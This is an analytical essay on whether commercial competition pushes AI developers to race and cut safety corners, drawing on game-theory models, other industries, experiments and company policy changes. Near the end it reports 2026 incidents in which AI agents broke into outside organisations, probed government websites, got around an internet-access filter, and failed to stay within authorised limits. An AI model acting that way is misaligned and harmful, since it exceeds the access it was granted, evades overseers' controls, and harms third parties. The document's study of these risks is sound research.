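The models consider only profit, which biases their results in two directions. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that a company whose leaders feared for their own lives, or cared about the public, would hold back sooner than the models predict. A company that feared a rival's victory would race for longer. A rule by which a firm accepts a 2% chance of disaster for 3% more profit counts only the end of the firm's income and leaves out the harm to anyone else.

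## How much of the pressure comes from the prize for being first?

A developer that cares only about profit has two separate reasons to move faster than would suit the industry as a whole. Its rivals bear part of the disaster risk it adds, and this hazard externality makes the problem resemble a commons. There is also a contest prize, the extra profit or position that goes to whoever gets ahead at the others' expense, which makes the problem a race.

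In the earlier example of five developers, rushing earned a developer an extra 30 but imposed an expected loss of 10 on each of the five. Suppose that 25 of the 30 is business taken from its rivals. If being early won nobody any business, the developer would gain only 5 by rushing and lose an expected 10, so it would hold back. It would also hold back, even with the prize, if it had to bear the whole expected loss of 50. It rushes only because being early wins business and the other developers bear most of the loss, so there is no single right way to divide the pressure between these two causes.

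### The price of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model to separate the two forces. Three developers go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI models and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer spends a fixed 5% of its computing power on safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. If any developer causes a disaster, all three lose everything. Otherwise each keeps a business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning the prize but does not guarantee it.

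Delay makes development safer in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. A year of that research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. If safety researchers learned nothing, going slower would only mean living with dangerous systems for longer, and neither racing developers nor an industry acting together would slow down.

Suppose three developers each have a business worth 100 and an equal chance of winning a prize worth 300. Each then expects 200 if there is no disaster. If one developer arrives a month later than its rivals, its chance of the prize falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs it 5, or 2.5% of the 200. Waiting another month for its money costs a further 0.25%. It will therefore accept the delay only if the chance of avoiding disaster rises by at least 2.75% in relative terms, for example from 40% to 41.1%.

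But each developer creates only a third of the danger. A delay that improves the odds by 2.75% when one developer slows down would improve them by about 8.3% if all three did. A racing developer therefore turns down any month of delay that would be worth less than 8.3% to the industry. The general formula for this hurdle is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ (kappa) measures how far a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, not the number 3.14. Gan sets r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one-half. Of the 8.3%, ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25, the hazard externality for 0.50 and the prize for 7.5.

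Under a common rule, all three developers arrive a month later. Nobody's chance of the prize changes, and together they count the whole reduction in danger, so they accept any month of delay that reduces the danger by at least 0.25%. They take 69 months instead of 18 to get through the takeoff period, and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 6%.

That rule nearly halts capability research, leaving it only 0.06% of computing power. Progress still continues because computing power doubles every six months. If the rule is allowed to add at most a year, the takeoff period lasts 30 months and the chance of disaster is 47%.

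### Removing one force at a time

Gan also calculated what would happen if only one of the two forces applied. The figure of 37 months in the table comes from applying his formula for arrival dates.

| Forces at work | Hurdle | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize and hazard externality | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
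| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the prize from the race cuts the chance of disaster from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first cuts the chance to 33%, and removing the prize after that closes only 39% of the original gap. On average over the two orders, removing the prize closes 65% of the gap.

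The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A developer that bears a third of the danger it creates weighs every benefit of speed three times as heavily against that danger, so a 2.5% gain from the prize adds 7.5% to the hurdle. Two people using the same model can therefore attribute different shares of the extra risk to the prize, such as nine-tenths and four-tenths.

The prize also matters less when the danger is smaller. If racing carries a 25% chance of disaster instead of 75%, removing the prize first closes 69% of the gap, and removing it second closes 20%.

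### What the numbers rest on

These inputs were assumed rather than measured. The three companies, the 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose the strength of the prize so that the model would produce that result. Impatience and the hazard externality explained only 0.75 of the 8.3 points, so the prize had to account for the rest.

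The model shows how strong the prize would have to be if profit-seeking developers knew the danger was this large and still raced this fast. It is therefore not independent evidence that the prize is powerful. Developers might instead be racing because they think the danger is much smaller, or because they fear what a rival would do if it won.

Beliefs about danger could change the answer completely. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. If racing carried a 10% chance of disaster, a month's delay would be worth only 0.63%. That is below the 0.75% threshold developers would face without any prize, so they would race even faster than Gan assumed, regardless of the prize. Gan replies that the risk estimate for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general estimate.

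Company accounts give some support to one of the assumptions in Gan's (2026) model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* reports that one frontier developer put at least 73% of its compute spending into things other than serving paying customers. The racing developers in the model put 55% there, counting both kinds of research. These figures don't measure how dangerous the research is or how much a head start is worth.

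The model's common rule also serves only the developers. Gan leaves out the public's losses in a disaster and its benefits from better AI, so 69 months is not an estimate of the best pace for society.

### Publishing, holding back and auditing

Suppose every developer published its capability research as soon as it had results. All three would then work from the same frontier, so moving faster would not help any of them win the prize. A developer that slowed the frontier by a month would slow it for everybody, so the danger would fall by the full amount instead of a third. Both forces would disappear, and each developer would choose the common rule's pace on its own.

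Gan acknowledges that real publication would fall short of this. A developer that delays publication has a head start until it publishes, it may keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what it publishes. The model also assumes that computing power keeps growing, though investors might spend less on research that every competitor gets for free. Because Gan treats disaster as a loss of control over AI, he leaves out people who might use published research to do harm.

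Restraint by one developer achieves much less. If one developer alone cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, because each has only one serious competitor left. The chance of disaster falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three developers. The rivals' response is still better than in the pasture model, where a neighbour adds animals when one herder holds back. With a smaller prize, however, rivals would react to a slight slowdown by speeding up. The developers in this model also set their speed only once, so unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, they cannot punish a rival that breaks a promise.

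Safety audits, such as those in the White House accord of September 2026, put no limit on speed. To estimate how much they might help, Gan modeled raising the share of computing power that every developer uses for safety from 5% to 25%. The developers responded by putting the other 75% into capability research. The chance of disaster fell from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule had also limited speed. When safety research was made a quarter more productive, the developers sped up, so the risk was 66% rather than the 63% it would have been at the old speed.

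Gan concludes only that audits will not slow the race. A fall of 21 percentage points would still be well worth having, but the calculation assumes that audits lead companies to spend five times as much of their computing power on safety, and the model does not show that they would.

### More competitors

Gan's hurdle rises from 5.0% with two developers to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, and the chance of disaster rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. Each newcomer is one more rival to take the prize from, and it reduces the share of the total danger that each developer creates. Gan assumes here that newcomers divide the existing danger without adding to it. If each newcomer instead adds as much danger as each existing developer, developers may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in his calculations for up to five developers.

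In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In their model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring disaster.

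They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, that a disaster is worth −100 to each of two firms, and that AGI brings disaster 60% of the time whoever builds it. The winner's expected payoff is then 40 − 60 = −20, and the loser's is −60. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects −40, which is better than the −60 it would expect if it stayed out and its rival built AGI.

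| | Rival stays out | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 0 | −60 |
| **Race** | −20 | −40 |

With these numbers the firms are in a stag hunt. Each will stay out if it is sure its rival will, but will race if it expects its rival to race, because staying out would not protect it from the disaster and racing at least gives it a chance of the prize. Dziuda gave the same reason for racing in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (UChicago Harris, 2026), saying that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

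The critical size also determines whether extra resources make AGI safer. More money or computing power per firm always brings AGI sooner. In a market below the critical size, it also makes AGI safer because firms have more to spend on safety, but above that size it makes disaster more likely. Restricting chips could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms. It is unclear whether the number of frontier developers today is above or below the critical size.

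*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this kind of situation a "suicide region", where firms race even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that a higher risk of disaster makes the region larger. In the earlier example, more danger made it easier for two developers to hold back, and the results differ because of what the loser gets. Those developers each kept half the profits if both were careful. In the "suicide region", almost everything goes to the winner and the follower faces "certain doom", so a developer gains no safety by letting a rival go first.

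### Releasing early, or waiting for someone else to

In these models, the prize goes to whoever develops a technology first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) is about when firms release a finished product. Each of two firms can release its product now, or test it for one period and then release it. Release reveals whether the product is safe. If it is unsafe, the firm pays for some of the harm and withdraws it. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half the market after its rival enters.

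Suppose a safe product earns 100 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs that firm 100. The two products are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe, and there is a 55% chance that they are unsafe. A period of testing would settle the question. Releasing now therefore brings an expected loss of 10 in the first period, and the firms would do best if both waited. The formulas in the paper give these expected profits over the two periods:

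| Market share that a lone early firm keeps | Both wait | Both release now | One releases alone | Its rival | What kind of game it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22.5 | 17.5 | 26 | 9 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 22.5 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 13.5 | Stag hunt |
| 60% | 22.5 | 17.5 | 17 | 18 | Waiting is dominant |

The danger is the same in every row. Changing only the first-mover advantage turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and then into a situation where competition does no harm.

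Firms can also wait too long for their own good. Suppose the chance that the products are unsafe is 60%, tests catch only three-quarters of unsafe products, and an early firm keeps 60% of the market. If both firms release now, each can expect 10, and if both wait, each can expect about 7. If only one releases, it can expect 4, while its rival watches what happens and can expect 16. Each firm therefore does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so both wait and expect about 7 instead of 10.

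As the chance of an unsafe product rises, the firms in this model go from releasing too early to waiting too long. When the danger is high enough, no firm releases early, whether they compete or cooperate.

"Too long" here refers to the firms' profits. The firms may bear only a small part of the harm, and Choi and colleagues find that when the harm to society is large, it is usually best for everyone if both firms wait. Learning from a rival's mistake also requires that people can survive and reverse it, so the argument fits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice much better than an AI that escapes human control.

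### Does being first bring a lasting advantage?

Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect a prize for being first. People who use a leading model generate data that its developer can use to improve it, and the improvements attract more users. Customers who have built a model into their work find it expensive to switch. Citing Korinek and Vipra, they add that AI increasingly does the programming work of building AI, so a developer with a better internal model can build the next one faster and might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up.

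In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that a lead would bring little lasting benefit. They write mainly about the United States and China, but much of their case also applies to companies. They point out that the space race ended when somebody reached the Moon, whereas AI development has no finish line. Users switch between models on cost and convenience, and few AI products become more valuable as more people use them.

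Knowledge also leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, and said little about how it worked, but DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson think the release itself helped rivals by showing that the approach worked. Developers can also train a model on a rival's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Leaks like these weaken the contest as open publication does, but they are slow and involuntary, so the leader stays ahead until the knowledge gets out.

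Recent rankings support the view that leads are short. GPT-4 topped a capabilities index for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and no model since has led for much longer than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead had changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. These figures count models, so they may overstate how often the leading company changes, since a company can overtake its own model.

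Followers are also close behind. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It also found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to fourteen.

At least for the models released so far, this is good evidence against the assumption in Armstrong and colleagues' model that the first to succeed wins everything. But a company could still win customers who stay after only a few weeks at the top, and capability scores do not measure revenue. Leads may also be short because companies are racing hard for them.

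There is less evidence about what would happen if AI took over most AI research. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would give anyone a durable lead. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, and think rivals would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. But a rival that stays the same number of months behind can still fall further behind in capability. If capability on some measure doubles every year, a leader four months ahead is 26% better. If it doubles every two months, that leader is four times better. In Gan's scenario, the second half of the takeoff takes about three months at full speed, so a developer four months behind would not yet have reached the halfway point when the leader finished.

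The danger depends heavily on how much a head start is worth. The chance of disaster is 75% if a head start improves the odds as much as Gan assumed, 49% if it improves them half as much, and 81% if it improves them twice as much.

Developers and governments can act only on the advantage they expect from being first. In a model by RAND, a US research organisation, the decision to accelerate depends on how the perceived benefits of being first compare with the perceived risks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that those who favour racing may overestimate the benefits, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. A developer that wrongly expects the winner to take everything will race as hard as if it were right, and its rivals will have to decide how to respond even if they think it is mistaken.

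## Does competition make developers less careful?

Many AI experts expect competition to make developers less careful. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks that AI could pose over the following five years. Competition that pushes companies or states to release unsafe systems tied for first in average severity. The experts estimated that, if nobody took new precautions, such competition would have a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

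These are opinions about the future, and the race models assume that developers trade care for speed. Studies of other industries, laboratory experiments and the developers' own record offer some evidence on whether rivals do this.

### Rushed science and lenient garages

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied this competition using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive in which every structure is scored on how well it fits the experimental data. They used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would earn. They compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with projects at the 10th.

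The promising projects were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to involve rival teams racing to publish. Teams finished these projects more than two months sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, the average promising structure was worse than about three-quarters of the unpromising ones.

Promising proteins might also be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job is to map many different proteins, and who publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality would have fallen just as much for promising proteins in these groups, but it fell less. In a separate survey, researchers who believed a project was very competitive said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks. The survey covered only what researchers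 said they would do, but together the two results make a good case that competition itself reduced quality.

Later teams repaired most of the damage by solving the same structures again, at about $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971.

Many US states leave car emissions testing to private garages, which have a different reason to be careless. A garage that fails a car may lose the owner's repair business. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, increased leniency, though by less each time.

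Competition had a larger effect on cars whose results were easiest to fake, which points to cheating rather than to cleaner cars in areas with many garages. For cars built before 1996, a mechanic measures the exhaust and can secretly test a cleaner car instead. For newer cars, the garage reads data from the car's own computer, which is harder to fake. New garages were also more lenient than established ones, perhaps because they had few regular customers and limits on what they could charge kept them from attracting more by cutting prices.

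Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found something similar in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011). Companies that sell bonds pay agencies to rate how likely the companies are to repay, and Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated the business. As a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults. But in 2015 Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries, so the evidence from emissions testing is stronger.

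Companies facing more competition can also be more careful. The study described in the CLS Blue Sky Blog post *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* found that such companies tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates.

### Aviation and the 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturers compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer over the decades. Will Hunt interviewed experts about the industry's use of AI for *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020) and found little evidence of a race to the bottom and some evidence of a slow race to the top. Strict safety regulation gave companies reason to adopt AI late, and rivals worked with each other and with regulators on common standards. Interviews cannot show how these companies would behave without that regulation.

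The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of competition making a developer less careful. In 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and the next year American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy hundreds of Airbus planes. Boeing responded by updating the 737, which was quicker than designing a new aircraft. It also promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need expensive simulator training.

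Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and Boeing left this software out of the pilots' manual. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Among other causes, a US House committee blamed competition with Airbus and the regulator, which had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees.

The 737 MAX shows that a firm can cut corners under competitive pressure even in an industry with a very good safety record. Boeing was trying to catch up with a competitor, like the follower in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But regulators around the world grounded the plane within days of the second crash, and the disaster cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Few AI developers could expect a hidden flaw to lead to such quick action and such large losses.

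### What separates the careful industries from the careless

Askell and colleagues expected companies to be careful when customers can recognise a dangerous product, but in two of the fields above, visible quality did not help. Anyone can look up a protein structure's quality score, but journals and colleagues still reward the team that publishes first. Car owners know which garages are lenient and choose them for that reason. Competition produces more of what people reward, which may be speed or a favourable result instead of safety.

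| Field | What the customer or audience rewards | Who bears the harm | When failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Being first | Scientists who have to repeat the work | When another team solves the structure again |
| Emissions tests | A pass | Everyone who breathes the air | Rarely, and nobody can trace the pollution to one garage |
| Credit ratings | A high rating | Investors | When borrowers default, often years later |
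| Airliners | Low cost and planes that do not crash | Passengers, crew, airlines and the manufacturer | At the first crash |

Frontier AI fits different rows of this table depending on the failure. If a model deletes a company's files, the customer notices quickly and may switch to a rival, so competition should make such failures rarer. If a model helps a criminal attack a hospital, the hospital is harmed, but the developer's paying customers may not notice. Some customers also want a model that refuses fewer requests, so developers face the same kind of pressure as the garages.

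The comparison with aviation is weakest for dangers inside a laboratory. Passengers' fear of crashes gives airlines a reason to demand safe planes, but customers don't see how a developer trains and tests a model before release. A failure at that stage may stay hidden, or people may first notice it when it harms someone who isn't a customer.

### An AI race between two people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, looked for the same pressure in an online game. They randomly paired participants, who each played a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. After five rounds, each round had a 20% chance of ending the game, so an average game should last nine rounds.

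Each player earned 1 in a round if both played safe, and 2 if both played unsafe. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. Whoever had taken the most steps at the end won 100, and tied players split the prize.

A player who won the race could still lose everything if they had made unsafe choices. The chance of this setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. In the 60% version, a winner who had chosen unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback. Players who lost the race did not face this risk.

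These rules imply the following expected earnings in a nine-round game:

| Maximum chance of a setback | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One always unsafe | Its safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

The 60% and 90% versions would be stag hunts if players had to choose one strategy for the whole game. But a player whose rival always plays safe can do better by playing unsafe just once, because a half-step lead is enough to win the whole prize. Even in the 90% version, playing unsafe once carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 instead of 59. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a player can win by being slightly less careful than a rival.

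Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed the experiment. From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time in the 10% version and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% versions. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how they played. The data supported neither prediction.

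The researchers added the 10% version later, with different players. These players chose unsafe more often, but about 69% of them came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% version. Once the analysis allowed for nationality and other characteristics, the difference in choices was no longer statistically clear.

### Following a rival, and falling behind

The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy their rivals. In the main analysis, the odds of a player choosing the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. That would raise an even chance of choosing it to about 70%. In a different statistical model, which the researchers had chosen in advance, the effect was weaker and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

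The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose safe, the odds of choosing unsafe were about a third higher for a player one step behind than for one who was level. This difference was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounted for players' first choices. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect was slightly reversed, with lower odds of choosing unsafe again for a player who was behind.

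The effect of a player's position is hard to measure because position depends partly on earlier choices. Players who choose the unsafe option move faster, so those who tend to choose it anyway are more likely to be ahead. This could hide a real fear of falling behind. The rules also gave players who were behind an extra reason to take risks, because a setback could hurt only players who won or tied. In real AI development, a company that is behind can still cause a disaster and suffer from it.

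The experiment's most serious limitation for this question is that every player had a rival. Without a group that played alone, we can't tell how much less careful competition made them. Setbacks also harmed only the player who caused them, and the prize of 100 was worth £2. The experiment does show that many people will match a rival's risky choice even when the risk to themselves is large. An executive may be tempted to do the same, but also has engineers, lawyers and a board, and has much more to lose.

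### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to seven AI models. They compared 60 records of play from each model with those of 340 people over the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
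| People | 56% |
| Gemini models (three) | 73% to 83% |

Within each version of the game, most models' choices varied less than people's did. Claude Opus 5, for example, played unsafe almost every time in the 10% version and almost never in the 90% version. People varied widely, and their records overlapped with those of several models.

Telling an AI model to play as a highly risk-seeking executive instead of a highly cautious one raised its share of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points. Among human players, measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played.

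A model can give sensible-looking answers without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested for this in another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It was right 97% of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22% of the time when updating the state of the race and 17% when calculating expected earnings. The researchers did not report the same test for the seven models in the comparison, so it is unclear how well those models understood the game.

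The team also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither model became steadily less careful as the number of players grew, and the payoffs also changed with the size of the race. These results show how particular models respond to particular prompts. We can learn little from them about the companies that built the models, so a low rate of unsafe choices by Claude is not evidence that Anthropic is careful.

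### When safety helps a firm to compete

In these games, being careful can only put a player at a disadvantage. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which safety helps a firm win business. One developer sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that might use it in a chatbot for customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money or reputation. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for extra training data to make such accidents rarer.

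An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more holidays, some of them to its rivals' customers. Each agency counts the customers it gains and ignores what its rivals lose, so the agencies spend more on safety than they would if they agreed to maximise their joint profit. Competitors in a race for a prize also ignore their rivals' losses, but here doing so makes the agencies more careful.

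Suppose five agencies sell fairly similar holidays, and doubling the amount of safety data halves the accident rate. If the developer provides little safety data itself, the paper's formulas imply that each agency will use 53% more than would be best for their joint profit. With two agencies, the figure is 15%.

More competitors do not always make products safer. With five agencies, each sells less than it would if there were only two, so it has less to gain from preventing accidents and uses about 17% less safety data. The five also spend about 3% less than would be best when customers' benefits from cheaper holidays are also counted. That calculation still leaves out the harm customers suffer from accidents.

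The developer's safety work helps all the agencies at once, but the developer negotiates its fee separately with each and collects only part of the benefit. Suppose the developer and each agency have equal bargaining power, agencies pay by subscription, and quadrupling the developer's data only doubles the data's value to an agency. As long as the agencies are adding data of their own, the developer will provide only about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but when each negotiates separately, none has a reason to pay for the benefit to the others.

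Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard for the developer would help here, if it is not so strict that the developer leaves the market. Large fines for accidents would also increase spending on safety, but they would reduce profits and might slow AI adoption.

The developer in the main version of this model spends too little on safety even though it has no competitors, so rivalry may not be the cause when a real developer does the same. Tsoy also considers only everyday failures such as toxic language or bad advice, not catastrophic risks, and assumes that being careful doesn't slow firms down. The model therefore gives a reason to expect competition to reduce everyday failures, but not to make developers cautious about the systems that worry them most.

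### Shorter tests

The most direct evidence that frontier developers have taken less care comes from reports about testing at OpenAI. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that the company had rushed to fit safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI launched the model the day before Google's annual developer conference.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to check OpenAI's next model, o3. Testers had six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests and found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

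Leads at the frontier have become much shorter since GPT-4. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a developer with a smaller lead is less able to take safety precautions without being overtaken.

There are other possible explanations for the shorter tests. Automated tests can do in days what people did in weeks. A company that releases several models a year may also need less time to test each one, because each differs less from the last. Tests are also expensive, and even a company with no rivals would like to save money. It is unclear from the reports how many dangers the shorter tests missed, which would be the best measure of whether OpenAI had become less careful.

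### Safety promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how it handles dangerous models. The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

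Competition explains this clause better than any incident does, because the clause applies only when a competitor acts. It resembles the strategy of players who start safe and then copy their opponent. If every developer had such a rule, none would start a race to the bottom, but one careless company could lead all the others to lower their standards towards its own. However, the existence of this written permission does not show that anyone has used it.

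OpenAI may also have thought that strict safeguards achieve less once a similar model is available without them. That reasoning can be sound for some dangers. For example, if criminals can already get help from one model, restricting another prevents less crime. The reasoning is weaker for a danger that each new model adds separately, such as the risk that the model escapes its developer's control.

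Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the original policy, published in 2023, the company had promised to pause development if its safeguards could not keep up with what its models could do. Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company would therefore be least likely to stop when the race was closest. The leader behaves the same way in Armstrong and colleagues' model, although that model assumes purely self-interested teams.

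The new condition makes rivalry part of the policy, so competitive pressure could explain it, but so could a change of belief. Anthropic may have concluded that a pause by one company would do little good, and in Gan's model one developer's restraint does achieve much less than a common limit. Cost may also have mattered, since Anthropic's revenue was growing quickly, which would have made a pause more expensive. These explanations overlap, because a pause is both expensive and of little use mainly when rivals carry on.

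### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their training six months after Anthropic weakened its promise. OpenAI did so after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. In August it announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

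Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. A month later it said it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

If rushing had been the dominant strategy at every moment, neither company would have stopped. But the incidents had changed their incentives by providing new evidence of danger and bringing bad publicity and the threat of lawsuits and stricter regulation. A company that cannot keep its agents inside a test environment may also need to stop to repair it. Any of these reasons would explain a short pause without any change in how the company regarded its rivals.

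The August pauses also required little sacrifice. A two-week delay matters when leads are so short, but it does not take a developer out of the race. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest training run.

On 20 September an agent that OpenAI was training got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked this decision to the 20 September incident, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, the immediate cause was something OpenAI's agents had done.

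OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The decision is stronger evidence of restraint than the training pauses, because OpenAI gave up a product launch while its rivals continued with theirs. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, at first with restricted access, on 30 September.

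Ordinary commercial caution could still explain the decision. Businesses do not want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, and they would discover the fault quickly, as airlines do with a dangerous plane. OpenAI also did not have to leave the market, because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra.

A change in OpenAI's beliefs is harder to rule out here than in August, because internal tests revealed the trouble and no customer had yet been harmed. But the tests came after a summer of public failures, when another accident would have especially damaged OpenAI. A long delay over a danger that customers did not mind and the public had not heard about would be stronger evidence that its beliefs had changed.

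## What would let competing developers hold back?

The pauses of 2026 followed accidents or worrying test results inside the companies that paused. For developers to hold back earlier and together, something has to change either what each gains by continuing or what each expects the others to do. The classic models suggest four ways to do this.

Hardin wanted an authority to enforce limits. A penalty for rushing works even in a prisoner's dilemma, where a promise to hold back would not. It can also make developers take account of the harm they may do to others. But the authority has to know where to set the limit. Canada controlled most of Newfoundland's cod grounds and still set the quotas too high.

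The villagers and fishers Ostrom studied wrote their own rules and watched each other. They knew things about the resource that officials did not, and most would follow the rules if they believed others were doing so. But rules that users write for themselves do little for people outside the group, such as those downstream of a village that looks after its pasture well but pollutes the river.

The usual answer to a race to the bottom is a minimum standard for all, which removes the reward for undercutting. But a standard does not limit the total risk. If a compulsory test halves the risk from each model and developers then release three times as many models, the overall risk rises by about half. A standard also binds only the developers the government can enforce it against.

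In a stag hunt, each developer prefers to stop if the others do, so assurance that they have stopped is enough and penalties aren't needed. But a developer that thinks the danger is small, or is very afraid of a rival winning, would use the others' stopping as a chance to pull ahead.

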